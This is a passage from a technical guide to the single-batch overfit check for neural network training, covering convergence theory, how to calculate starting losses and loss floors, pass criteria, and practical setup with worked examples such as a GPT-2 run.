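Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, used a version of the PL condition that applies only along the path of training. This reduced the required number of hidden units to 4·ln(n/ε), where ε is the probability of failure. For ten examples and a 1% chance of failure, that is 28 units. The loss keeps falling as long as every example has at least one active unit, which was not the case for the network that missed one of its two examples. The number of units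 needed to make it likely that every example has an active unit at the start grows only logarithmically with n.

The theorem requires the inputs to be nearly perpendicular. For ten inputs of length 1, with labels of equal size and the same angle between every pair of inputs, that angle must be within about two degrees of 90. Random data meet this condition once each of the n inputs has on the order of n² numbers, but photographs usually don't. The theorem also assumes that each output weight starts at least as large as the length of the same unit's input weight vector, which PyTorch's default settings don't ensure.

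The requirement on angles reflects real failures. Dana and colleagues cite work by Boursier and Flammarion on early alignment, in which the units turn toward a single shared direction near the start of training. If the examples are highly correlated, the network can then fail to fit them all, and Boursier and Flammarion constructed general cases where this happens. Du and colleagues' 2018 paper also cites negative results about the shape of the loss, by Safran and Shamir and by Yun and colleagues. So training can get stuck even when the code is correct and a perfect fit exists, and no theorem rules this out for every small network. A wide network, random initialization and varied examples make it less likely.

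A practitioner can also compute the Gram matrix directly by taking the gradient of each output on each example, then the inner product of every pair of gradients. For ten photographs and ten classes, the matrix is only 100 by 100. A smallest eigenvalue close to zero indicates that gradient descent will remove some errors slowly or not at all.

### Deep networks and transformers

Convergence is harder to guarantee in deeper networks. Chen and Moore, whose hand-built weights fit the data at any depth, also showed that a deep network's Jacobian, the table of gradients from which the Gram matrix H is computed, can lose rank. The smallest eigenvalue of H is then zero, and one pattern of errors stops shrinking. The set of weights where this happens has zero volume, so training in finite steps will almost certainly miss it, but gradients can also become very small nearby. Each gradient contains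 a product of activation slopes, up to one per layer, and this product is tiny when many of the slopes are small.

In *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, Mu and Klabjan (2026) proved a weaker result that holds for feedforward networks with smooth activations, whatever their width, depth, initial weights or data. If the learning rate shrinks suitably as the weights grow, the smallest squared gradient over T updates falls at least as fast as 1/T^(1/L), where L is now the number of layers. Halving this bound takes 4 times as many updates with two layers and 1,024 times as many with ten. Deeper networks also converged more slowly in their experiments on CIFAR-10. But a gradient of zero doesn't imply a loss of zero, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that a network will pass the overfit check.

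Both kinds of theorem exist for transformers. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) gives an exponential rate of convergence to a global minimum, under conditions on the learning rate and the starting weights. Wang's result covers the common design in which each block normalises its input first. It requires only the last feedforward block to be wider than N·d, where N is the number of examples and d the number of values in each output. With ten examples of 768 output values each, that block would need more than 7,680 units, whereas the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 in each feedforward block.

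Gradient descent can also converge much more slowly than exponentially. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026), a one-layer transformer learns to imitate another model, and its excess loss after T updates is proportional to 1/T. The paper proves matching upper and lower bounds, so a better analysis can't improve the rate. The loss falls exponentially only in one special case, where the attention weights start at their ideal values.

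### What the proofs leave out

An overfit check with a single fixed batch and plain gradient descent is close to the setting of the theorems, because every update uses the whole training set. The learning rate is very different, however. With ten examples and λ0 = 0.1, the 2018 theorem allows a rate of about 0.001, ignoring constant factors. At that rate, it guarantees a 10,000-fold reduction in squared error only after about 184,000 updates, while TU Berlin's students get 1,000 updates for the whole check.

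Practitioners use larger steps, and Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured what happens then. They tracked the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. On a quadratic loss with curvature a, each update with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa. With a = 20, a learning rate of 0.09 gives −0.8, so the weights jump from side to side but get closer. A rate of 0.11 gives −1.2, so they diverge. The weights converge only if the curvature is below 2/η.

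Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness of real networks tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there. In this regime, which they named the edge of stability, the loss jumps up and down over short periods but still falls over longer ones. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with cross-entropy, training took 3,700 updates at a learning rate low enough to avoid this regime and 1,000 at a higher one. In a larger network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when training used extremely small steps, so a learning rate that was safe at the start could be hundreds of times too high later.

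The descent arguments in the proofs above don't apply in this regime, because they assume that the loss falls at every update. Cohen and colleagues' results are still reassuring for the check, because they show that spikes in the loss curve are normal and that wide networks, shallow networks and easy tasks sharpen less. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) still treats 2/η as the general threshold for gradient descent on a full training set. Momentum adds part of the previous step to the next one, and its usual form, set to 0.9, raises the threshold to 3.8/η. Much larger steps can fail altogether. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) lists studies that found cycles and chaotic behaviour, as well as a proof that very large steps can't reach a global minimum from every start.

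Most of the proofs also use squared error, while classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy, whose gradients shrink as the fit improves. In a simple linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, the margin z by which the correct class's score exceeds the others grows at a rate of about e^(−z), so z grows like ln t and the loss falls like 1/t. Reaching a loss of 0.001 therefore takes about ten times as many updates as reaching 0.01. With squared error, each tenfold reduction takes about the same number of updates.

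Larger steps also speed this up. In *SGD with Large Learning Rates*, Emmanouilidis, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved that the cross-entropy loss can fall in proportion to 1/T² if the learning rate grows in proportion to the planned number of updates T. They assume that a linear classifier can separate the classes, which is nearly always true for ten photographs with thousands of pixels each. The rate holds for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer, fixed output weights and activations whose slope never gets close to zero. Cross-entropy can also need less width. Satpathi and Srikant cite a result by Ji and Telgarsky that the width needed for two classes grows only as a power of log n, but the proof uses a property of networks with one hidden layer that deep networks lack.

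Adam, the optimiser that many practitioners would use for the check, divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. The equation du/dt = H(y − u) no longer holds, because every entry of H acquires scaling factors that change with each update. Wang's theorem covers only plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, and Wang leaves Adam, random batches and weight decay to future work. Adam also failed to memorise the random labels in Ketha and Ramaswamy's experiment. Fitting a whole training set is much harder than fitting ten examples, but for now the expectation that Adam will pass the check rests on experience rather than proof.

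## What loss the run should reach

The loss floor and the network's expected loss before its first update are worth calculating before the run. Each usually takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### The starting loss

If the untrained scores are all close to zero, the starting loss is about ln K for K classes, whatever the labels are. That is 0.69 for two classes, 2.30 for ten, 6.91 for 1,000 and 10.82 for GPT-2's vocabulary. Some mistakes change this number in a recognisable way. With ten photographs in ten classes, a starting loss of 23 suggests that the code adds up the ten losses instead of averaging them. A loss of 3.32 suggests that it uses base-2 logarithms, and 6.91 suggests that the output layer still has 1,000 classes.

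When the classes are balanced, ln K is also the lowest possible loss for a network that ignores its inputs. When they aren't, such a network can do better by giving the common classes higher probabilities. If one label in ten is positive, predicting 0.5 for every example gives an average loss of 0.69, but predicting 0.1 gives only −(0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9) = 0.33. Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* recommends setting the output bias so that the network starts by predicting 0.1, which for a single yes-or-no score means a bias of ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2. Otherwise the network mostly learns the bias in its first updates, and the loss curve looks like a hockey stick, with a steep drop before it flattens.

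For squared error, the equivalent starting point is to predict the mean of the targets, which gives a loss equal to their variance. The targets 46, 48, 52 and 54 have a mean of 50 and a variance of 10. A network whose outputs start near zero has a loss of about 50² + 10 = 2,510, and setting the output bias to 50 at initialization lowers it to about 10. Code that halves the squared error will report 5 instead of 10.

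The starting loss can be far off even when the rest of the code is correct. The notebook *makemore MLP* trains a network with 3,481 weights to predict the next character of a name from the previous three. There are 27 possible characters, the letters and a full stop that marks the end, so the loss should start near ln 27 = 3.30. It starts at 17.77. The notebook draws every weight from a standard normal distribution, and each score is the sum of 100 of those weights, each multiplied by a hidden value between −1 and 1. Scores can therefore differ by 10 or more, and the network starts out giving wrong characters high probabilities. Multiplying the output weights by 0.01 and setting the output biases to zero would bring the starting loss close to 3.30. The bad start did no lasting harm in this case, since the loss still came within 0.005 of its floor in 1,000 updates.

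### Identical inputs with different answers

That floor was well above zero. The notebook's small set has 32 examples, made from the names emma, olivia, ava, isabella and sophia. For emma, the network has to predict e from three blanks, m from two blanks and an e, and so on up to the full stop after "mma". All five names start with the same three blanks, but the correct next letters are e, o, a, i and s, so the loss on those examples can't reach zero.

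The network sees the same input five times and has to give the same probabilities each time. Its total loss on those five examples is

−(ln q_e + ln q_o + ln q_a + ln q_i + ln q_s)

where each q is the probability of that letter. The five probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so their product is largest, and the loss smallest, when each is 1/5. Each example then costs ln 5 = 1.61. The other 27 contexts occur only once, so their losses can approach zero. The floor is therefore

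5 ln 5 / 32 = 0.251

After 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.1, the notebook's loss was 0.2561, just above the lowest possible loss of 0.2515. Even if the whole difference came from the 27 unambiguous examples, the network gave the right character a typical probability of about 99.5%. It predicted s at the start of every name, so 28 of its 32 predictions were right, which is the most any network could have got.

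The same count works for any classifier. If an input occurs m times and c of those copies have a given label, the best probability for that label is c/m, and those c copies add c × ln(m/c) to the total loss. Two copies of one photograph with different labels, in a set of ten, raise the lowest possible average loss to 2 ln 2 / 10 = 0.14. With squared error, the best prediction for a repeated input is the mean of its targets, so targets of 1 and 3 leave a loss of 1 on each copy. The count should use the arrays that enter the network, because cropping an image or cutting a text short can make two different inputs identical.

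### Floors built into the objective

Label smoothing replaces each label with a softer target. With smoothing of 0.1 and ten classes, the usual version spreads a probability of 0.1 evenly over all ten classes, which leaves 0.91 on the correct class and 0.01 on each of the others. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these targets:

−(0.91 × ln 0.91 + 9 × 0.01 × ln 0.01) = 0.086 + 0.414 = 0.500

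Code that spreads the 0.1 over only the nine wrong classes has a floor of 0.545. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the same smoothing gives a floor of 1.41. When the 0.1 is spread over all ten classes, a network reaches the floor when the correct score leads each of the others by ln 91 = 4.5, and a larger lead raises the loss. A lead of 20 gives a loss of 1.8, even though every answer is right.

A penalty on the weights also raises the lowest loss the run can reach. For a single weight w with the loss (w − 1)² + λw², where λ sets the strength of the penalty, the minimum is at w = 1/(1 + λ). The loss there is λ/(1 + λ), or about 0.09 for λ = 0.1.

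Constants matter too. In *Loss of single batch optimization*, a thread on the forum of PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, someone asks whether the loss on a single batch should reach zero. The reply is that it should for standard loss functions, but that subtracting a constant could make the same loss converge to −100 with no effect on training. Probabilistic regression is a common case. The loss for a target y under a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

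ln σ + 0.92 + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

With σ fixed at 1, the floor is 0.92. If the network also predicts σ, it can fit μ exactly and then shrink σ, so the loss falls without limit unless the code sets a minimum σ. With a minimum of 0.01, the floor is ln 0.01 + 0.92 = −3.69.

### Why cross-entropy never arrives

With hard labels and no identical inputs labeled differently, cross-entropy loss can approach zero but never reach it. For a single example, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the correct class's score minus the logarithm of the sum of e^score over the other classes. When m is large, the loss is close to e^(−m), so increasing m by 2.3 divides the loss by about ten. A margin of 4.6 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a margin of 6.9 gives about 0.001.

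Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on a linear classifier never reaches a minimum if some direction in weight space classifies every example correctly. Moving the weights in that direction increases every example's margin and so lowers its loss. The slope in that direction is never zero at finite weights, so gradient descent keeps going. After t updates, the loss has fallen like 1/t, the slow rate described earlier, and the weights have grown in proportion to ln t.

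They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes, without regularisation:

| Passes | Training loss | Training error | Size of the last layer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 16.5 |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 20.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 25.9 |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 27.5 |

Soudry and colleagues describe the loss as falling approximately as 1/t. The losses they report fall faster, by a factor of about 3,000 over 80 times as many passes. Their theorem covers linear models, and a deep network can probably increase its margins faster because several layers grow at once.

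You can learn little about the pipeline from most of this late progress. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that after small networks trained on modular arithmetic reached 100% training accuracy, the updates mainly scaled up all the scores together. This lowers the loss without changing any predictions. With two classes, doubling the scores raises a margin from 5 to 10 and lowers the loss from 0.0067 to 0.000045.

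### When the computed loss is exactly zero

Eventually the computer rounds the loss to zero. The usual calculation subtracts the largest score from every score, then sums the exponentials. For a correctly classified example, the sum is 1 + e^(−m). A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits, so adding anything smaller than 2^(−24) to 1 gives exactly 1, whose logarithm is zero. This happens once m exceeds 24 ln 2, or about 16.6. Prieto and colleagues call this rounding Softmax Collapse.

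*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives corresponding margins of 36.7 for 64-bit numbers and 5.5 for bf16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits. In one of its examples, the scores are 9, −9 and −9, and the first class is correct. The true loss is about 0.00000003, but standard 32-bit code returns zero.

In bf16, rounding begins at a loss high enough to affect the check. The next number above 1 is 1.0078, so an example's computed loss drops from about 0.0078 straight to zero, and a threshold of 0.001 on one example is the same as a threshold of zero. Converting the scores to 32 bits before the loss function avoids this.

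The reply on the PyTorch forum predicts a small loss rather than exactly zero because of limited precision, which is reasonable for squared error. Near 50, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.000004 apart, so an output one step away from its target has a squared error of about 10^(−11). With cross-entropy, limited precision is the reason the loss can reach exactly zero.

Rounding also distorts the gradient. Past the cutoff, the gradient for the correct class becomes zero while the gradients for the wrong classes stay slightly positive. With Adam, this can make the loss spike long after the network has memorised the training set. Adam divides by a running measure of recent gradient size, which shrinks while the gradients are almost zero. If an example then slips back below the cutoff, its gradient returns to normal size, Adam divides it by a tiny number, and the weights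 jump.

In one of Barron and colleagues' runs, the spike came after about 1,250 updates, which is within the length of some overfit checks. That run used a much smaller value than usual for ε, a constant that Adam adds to the divisor. Rewriting the loss function so that it never adds 1 to e^(−m) removed the spikes. Barron and colleagues note that such large margins are uncommon in ordinary large-scale training, but memorising ten examples for thousands of updates can easily produce them. A spike after a long stretch of zero loss is therefore weak evidence of a fault.

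### Objectives with fresh randomness

Some training objectives draw new random numbers at every update, so the loss varies even when the weights don't change. The floor is then the lowest loss the network can reach when averaged over all possible draws. This can be above zero even if the network has memorised every example.

Dropout is the simplest case. Suppose n hidden units contribute equally to one output, the target is 1, and dropout removes each unit with probability 0.5 and doubles the rest. If the average output is v, the random removals give it a variance of v²/n, so the expected squared error is

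(v − 1)² + v²/n

This has the same form as the weight penalty above, with λ = 1/n, so the floor is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one unit and about 0.01 for 100. With cross-entropy the floor can be much lower, because a single surviving unit with a large weight can be enough to pick the right class.

Dropout has to be off for the loss to approach zero. Setting the dropout probability to zero is safer than switching the whole model to evaluation mode, because evaluation mode also changes how any batch normalisation layers behave. Layer normalisation does the same calculation in training and evaluation modes.

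A diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, learns to remove noise. Each update takes an example x, draws a noise level and fresh standard normal noise ε, and computes a·x + b·ε, where the noise level sets a and b, and a² + b² = 1. The network predicts ε from this mixture. If its outputs start near zero, the mean squared error starts near 1, because the square of a standard normal number averages 1.

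With one training example, the lowest possible loss is zero, because a network that has memorised x can subtract a·x from the mixture and divide by b to recover ε. With two examples, it may be impossible to tell from the mixture which one it contains. Suppose the examples are the numbers 1 and −1, and a and b are equal. A mixture of exactly 0 could then come from 1 with ε = −1 or from −1 with ε = 1, so the best guess for ε is 0, which is always off by 1. Averaged over all mixtures at this noise level, the lowest possible squared error is 0.45.

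Photographs are much easier to tell apart. The uncertainty lies only in the directions in which the examples differ. For n examples there are at most n − 1 such directions, and the squared error in each is less than 1. For ten CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072 numbers each, the lowest possible loss is therefore below 9 / 3,072 ≈ 0.003. Getting near it can still take a very long time, because the network receives new noise at every update.

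A variational autoencoder turns each example into a probability distribution over short codes, draws a random code from it, and reconstructs the example from the code. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus the KL divergence, a penalty for how far that distribution is from a standard normal one. With a single example, the network can reconstruct it without using the code, and both terms can be zero. With n different examples, the code has to identify which one to reconstruct, so for near-perfect reconstructions the penalty averages at least ln n, or 2.30 for ten examples. Blurrier reconstructions with a smaller penalty may give a lower total, so the lowest loss the network can reach depends on how the two terms are weighted.

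The loss floor is easy to calculate only if the examples, their targets and every random draw that affects the loss stay the same from one update to the next. For a diffusion model, the noise and noise levels can be drawn once and stored, or the random seed can be reset before each update. The task is then ordinary regression on fixed inputs, with a floor of zero. For a variational autoencoder, it is simplest to set the weight of the KL penalty to zero and use the mean of each latent distribution as the code. Random crops and other augmentation also have to be fixed, or the network will have to keep fitting new images.

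### Choosing a pass mark

Perfect accuracy is the easiest criterion to explain and doesn't depend on the scale of the loss, but it is weak. If the correct class gets a probability of 0.11 and the other nine share the rest equally, accuracy is 100% while the loss is 2.21, barely below its starting value. A pipeline with the double softmax bug can pass an accuracy check in this way.

In *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) share Goodfellow and colleagues' concern that it is unclear what accuracy would point to an error. On a small set, the practitioner can calculate the best possible accuracy, which is 87.5% for the five names.

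A fixed threshold on the loss, such as 0.001, is stricter. A classifier with hard labels that reaches this loss typically gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%. For squared error, how strict the threshold is depends on the units of the target. If people's heights have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, a loss of 0.001 means a typical error of about 3 centimetres, nearly a third of the spread. If the heights are measured in centimetres, the same predictions have a loss of 10.

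The most reliable test is how much of the gap between the expected starting loss and the floor the run closes, and 99% is a reasonable pass mark. With ten classes and hard labels, that means a loss of 0.023. For the five names, the gap from 3.30 to 0.25 is about 3.04, and the notebook's run finished 0.0046 above the floor, or 0.15% of the gap. Using a bad initial loss such as 17.77 in place of the expected starting loss would make the test too lenient. Meeting a stricter mark mostly requires the network to produce larger scores.

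The table shows how correct pipelines do under each criterion.

| Small set | 100% accuracy | Loss below 0.001 | 99% of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten photographs, hard labels | Pass | Pass, after more updates | Pass |
| Ten photographs, smoothing of 0.1 | Pass | Fail, floor is 0.500 | Pass |
| Five names | Fail, 87.5% at most | Fail, floor is 0.251 | Pass |

The course rule from TU Berlin, a loss of roughly zero after 1,000 updates, would also have reported a bug in the five-name run.

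A low average loss can still hide a few bad examples, especially in a larger set. Among 1,000 examples, four could each have a loss of 5, which means the network gives the right answer a probability below 1%, while the average stayed at 0.02. Printing the largest individual loss as well would reveal them. If no input has conflicting labels and no individual loss is above ln 2 = 0.69, the correct class has a probability of at least one half on every example. A mislabelled or misaligned example that the network has not yet memorised will usually have the largest loss.

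## Setting up and running the check

The loss floor depends on the examples and on which training features stay on, so the practitioner chooses both before calculating it. Most of these choices have a safe default, but practitioners disagree about how large the small set should be.

### Where the examples come from

The easiest small set to use is one batch from the real data loader, the code that reads stored examples, preprocesses them and groups them into batches. The practitioner fetches the batch once, keeps it in memory and trains on it at every update. In *Model Development*, a lab exercise on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes), students load 32 training images as a single batch and reuse it 250 times. The loading and preprocessing code runs only once, but it is the same code that the full run will use.

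Another way is to cut the dataset down to the small set and let the normal training loop read it again on every pass. This tests more of the pipeline, including shuffling and repeated reading, but it also adds ways to fail that are unrelated to the model. For example, many loaders have an option to discard an incomplete last batch. With ten examples, a batch size of 128 and that option on, the loader returns no batches, so the loop finishes without an update and the loss stays at its starting value. The lab's training code guards against this by counting the examples and updates in each pass and stopping if either count is wrong.

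A practitioner can also build the batch by hand, before any loader exists. A notebook titled *GPT-2*, which follows a video lesson by Karpathy on rebuilding that model, takes 129 consecutive tokens from a file of Shakespeare's plays. The first 128 are the inputs and the last 128 are the correct answers, so each answer is the token that follows its input. The notebook arranges each set as four sequences of 32. A hand-built batch tests the model, the loss and the optimiser, but not the loader.

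It makes sense to run the check on a fixed batch first and, once that passes, to run it with the same examples going through the full loading code. If only the second run fails, the fault is probably in the loading code.

Someone should look at the examples, whatever their source, because the overfitting check wouldn't reveal garbled images. Networks can memorise random pixels too. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Karpathy advises turning the numbers back into pictures or text immediately before they enter the model, because only that point shows what the network receives. With ten photographs this takes a minute.

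The labels need to vary, because a network can fit a single repeated label without using its inputs. With K equally common labels, a loss well below ln K means that the network's output depends on its inputs. Some datasets are sorted by class, so their first 32 examples may all have the same label. Even a random draw of 32 from ten equally common classes misses at least one class about 31% of the time. The developers of PyTorch Lightning, a library of ready-made training loops, suggest two examples per class, which avoids both problems.

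### Two examples or a thousand

Karpathy's essay allows a batch of as few as two examples, while some people who train language models prefer about 1,000. The case for a very small set is that correct pipelines rarely fail on it, training takes seconds, and a person can inspect every prediction.

A large set is more likely than two examples to include whatever breaks the code, such as a text too long for the model, a character that the tokeniser (the code that splits text into tokens) handles badly, or a batch of texts with very different lengths. Code usually pads shorter texts with filler tokens and masks out the filler, so a mistake in the mask can't appear if all the texts have the same length. The table gives the chance that a random small set includes at least one example of a rare kind.

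| Random examples | Kind found in 1 example in 100 | Kind found in 1 example in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 32 | 28% | 3% |
| 128 | 72% | 12% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Including a rare example is not always enough to expose a fault. One mangled text in 1,000 barely changes the average loss and shows up only in the largest individual loss.

A larger set also makes failures harder to interpret. It is more likely to contain duplicates or near-duplicates with different labels, and the network needs more capacity and more updates to fit it. A failure on 1,000 examples could come from conflicting labels, too little capacity, too few updates, or a bug.

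| Small set | What it can test | Other reasons a correct pipeline may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 example | Loss, gradients and optimiser work together | Learning rate |
| 2 to 10 examples, different labels | Inputs also affect the output | Learning rate, near-duplicates |
| One full batch | Also the real batch shape, and padding if lengths vary | Also conflicting labels |
| About 1,000 examples in several batches | Also shuffling, incomplete batches and uncommon formats | Also too few updates or too small a model |

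The two sizes test different code, so both are worth running. The small set should come first, because when it fails there are few possible causes. It can also include difficult cases on purpose, such as the longest text, the shortest text and one with unusual characters. Eight examples chosen this way can test padding better than 100 random ones. The larger set may still contain cases that nobody thought to include.

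### What to switch off

Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training examples, should be off because, as Karpathy warns, it is another possible source of bugs at this stage. Label smoothing and dropout should also be off because they raise the lowest loss the model can reach, although a little dropout may be worth keeping when checking language models.

Weight decay shrinks the weights during training, and its effect on the check depends on the optimiser. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, multiplies each weight by slightly less than 1 at every update. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and PyTorch's default decay of 0.01, the weights shrink by about 0.3% over 1,000 updates, which is too little to affect the check. PyTorch's plain Adam instead adds the decay to the gradient. As the network fits its examples, the gradient of the loss shrinks until the decay term can dominate it, and the loss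 may then stop well above zero. The printed loss doesn't reveal the cause, because the optimiser applies the decay separately. Setting the decay to zero avoids the problem with either optimiser.

Learning-rate schedules can reduce the rate too early on a small training set because many of them count passes through the data. Karpathy's example is an ImageNet schedule that divides the learning rate by ten at pass 30. With 1.28 million images and a batch size of 256, that happens after about 150,000 updates, but when the small set is a single batch, it happens after 30. If the schedule divides by ten again every 30 passes, the whole run can't move the weights further than about 33 updates at the full rate would, however long it lasts. Karpathy keeps the learning rate constant until the end of a project.

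Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero, has a similar effect. If it lasts 1,000 updates and the check lasts 250, the learning rate never exceeds a quarter of its intended value.

Early stopping has to be off too. It ends training when the validation loss stops improving, and in an overfit check that loss should soon get worse. Code that restores the weights with the best validation loss at the end of training can cause a similar problem. Those weights may come from an early pass, before the network had memorised anything, so a successful run can look like a failed one.

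After the check passes, the practitioner can turn these features back on one at a time, rerunning the check after each. Each feature may contain its own bug, and adding only one per run makes it easy to tell which one caused a failure. If a feature changes the loss floor, the practitioner has to recalculate the floor before the run.

### Optimiser and learning rate

Karpathy's default for early experiments is Adam with a learning rate of 0.0003. He finds that Adam tolerates a badly chosen learning rate much better than stochastic gradient descent does, which matters more for this check than getting the best possible result. A pipeline that will use a different optimiser in the full run needs a second check with that optimiser, because its code can also contain faults.

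The best learning rate depends on the size of the network. Adam moves most weights by about the learning rate on its first update and usually by no more than that later, so over a whole run a weight moves at most roughly the learning rate times the number of updates. At a learning rate of 0.0003, that is 0.015 in 50 updates. This can be enough for a network like GPT-2, because its 124 million weights all move a little in a useful direction. The lab's network has about 102,000 weights, and its students use a learning rate of 0.01, so each weight can move by up to about 2.5 in their 250 updates. At 0.0003, the limit would be 0.075. A small network may therefore need a higher learning rate or a longer run.

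If the loss falls slowly or jumps around at the default learning rate, rates ten times higher and ten times lower are worth trying before looking for a bug. An exercise in the lab compares rates of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1 with the same network, data, random seed and number of passes. At 0.00001, a weight can move only about 0.0025 in 250 updates, so a correct pipeline could easily look broken.

### How many updates to allow

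Many training scripts set the length of a run in passes over the data, which is a poor unit for small sets. Thirty passes over 50,000 images with a batch size of 128 make about 11,700 updates, while 30 passes over one batch make 30. Another exercise in the lab trains on 512 images for 30 passes, or only 120 updates. It is meant to show the validation loss getting worse, so it doesn't need a perfect fit, but an overfit check of that length might well stop too early.

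Measurements by Attri and Guth show how far apart the two units can be. They took a convolutional network four times as wide as their base design and recorded how many passes it needed to reach 95% training accuracy on sets of 3,125 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The results fitted a simple formula:

passes = a + b / n

where n is the number of examples. With the batch size and learning rate fixed, b was between 72,000 and 78,000 for true labels, random labels and random pixels alike. The value of a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels.

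The batch size in these runs was 108, so each pass made about n/108 updates. Multiplying the formula by n/108 gives the number of updates:

updates ≈ b / 108 + a × n / 108

With true labels and b at 75,000, this is about 694 + 0.095n. The table applies the formula to three set sizes.

| Images | Passes, true labels | Updates, true labels | Passes, random labels | Updates, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
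| 3,125 | 34 | 1,000 | 59 | 1,700 |
| 12,500 | 16 | 1,900 | 41 | 4,700 |
| 50,000 | 12 | 5,500 | 36 | 16,800 |

Training on 3,125 images takes nearly three times as many passes as training on the full dataset, but less than a fifth of the updates. Twelve passes are enough for the full dataset, but stopping after 12 passes on the smaller set would give the network only about 350 updates, roughly a third of what it needs.

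Attri and Guth don't know why a larger set needs fewer passes even when the labels are random and the examples have nothing useful in common. One clue is that the effect weakened or disappeared for random pixels when they raised the batch size and learning rate along with the set size.

The formula doesn't extend to the sizes most people use for the check. For ten images it gives about 7,500 passes, with one update per pass, but the loss in the five-name notebook got close to its floor on 32 examples in only 1,000 updates. Attri and Guth offer the formula as a summary of their measurements and warn against using it for precise extrapolation. The formula is also only for reaching 95% accuracy, and getting the loss close to its floor takes longer.

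The number of updates recommended for smaller sets varies widely. Karpathy's lesson uses 50 updates for 128 tokens, the Fashion-MNIST lab uses 250 for 32 images, and the TU Berlin course uses 1,000 for one batch. People who train a model to memorise about 1,000 texts may allow 5,000 to 10,000. A reasonable starting point is 1,000 updates for a single batch and several thousand for a set of 1,000 examples. If the loss is still falling steadily at the end, doubling the number of updates takes less effort than searching for a bug that may not exist.

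Even the longer runs take little time for small networks. Attri and Guth's 240 runs, on up to 50,000 images each, took a median of about a minute on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. The longest took 17 minutes.

### The loop and what to record

In pseudo-code, the check on a single batch looks like this:

```
set the random seed
turn off augmentation, label smoothing and schedules
inputs, labels = first batch from the training loader
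model = new model with dropout 0
optimiser = Adam(model, learning rate 0.0003, weight decay 0)

repeat 1,000 times:
    clear the old gradients
    scores = model(inputs)
    losses = loss of each example
    stop with an error if any loss is not finite
    compute the gradients of the mean loss
    record the mean loss, the largest loss and the gradient size
    let the optimiser update the weights

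run the normal evaluation code on the same batch
compare the final loss with the pass mark
```

Fixing the random seed makes two runs of the same code give the same or nearly the same result. Without a fixed seed, a practitioner who changes a line and sees the check pass can't tell whether the change or a better random initialization was responsible.

The loop should record the loss at every update, without smoothing. Averaging over 100 updates can hide a spike or make the loss appear to be falling after it has leveled off. Each recorded value comes from the weights before that update, so the entry for step 0 is the starting loss and can be compared with the expected value.

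The size of the gradient helps to explain a flat loss curve. If the gradient is exactly zero from the start, something has probably cut the connection between the loss and the weights. If the gradient is large, the optimiser may be updating the wrong weights or the learning rate may be far too high. Checking once that every weight receives a gradient is also useful, because a network can memorise ten examples even if half of its layers never change. In some models, such as those that send each input through only a few of their layers, weights can receive no gradient even when nothing is wrong.

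Karpathy also likes to plot the predictions for a fixed batch during training. Predictions that wobble a lot suggest instability, and the amount of jitter makes a very high or very low learning rate easy to recognise. For a small set, the plot has a few dozen lines at most.

The last step in the pseudo-code matters because a project's final results usually come from separate evaluation code. Running that code on memorised examples tests it on a case with a known answer. If the training loop reports 100% accuracy and the evaluation code reports 60% on the same batch, the two are doing different things.

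### A single batch on GPT-2

*GPT-2 Training Guide* and the Shakespeare notebook, two write-ups of the GPT-2 exercise, each report the losses from training a new model with AdamW for 50 updates at a learning rate of 0.0003. The notebook then repeats the run with a fresh batch at each update. An untrained model should start with a loss near 10.82.

| Step | Guide, one batch | Notebook, one batch | Notebook, fresh batches |
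|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.06 | 10.77 | 11.05 |
| 1 | 6.67 | 8.23 | 9.78 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 7.90 | 9.54 |
| 12 | not shown | 4.87 | 7.91 |
| 13 | not shown | 7.98 | 7.51 |
| 47 | 0.0030 | 2.52 | 6.30 |
| 49 | 0.0029 | 2.28 | 6.74 |

The guide's run passes any reasonable test, since its loss of 0.0029 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 99.7%.

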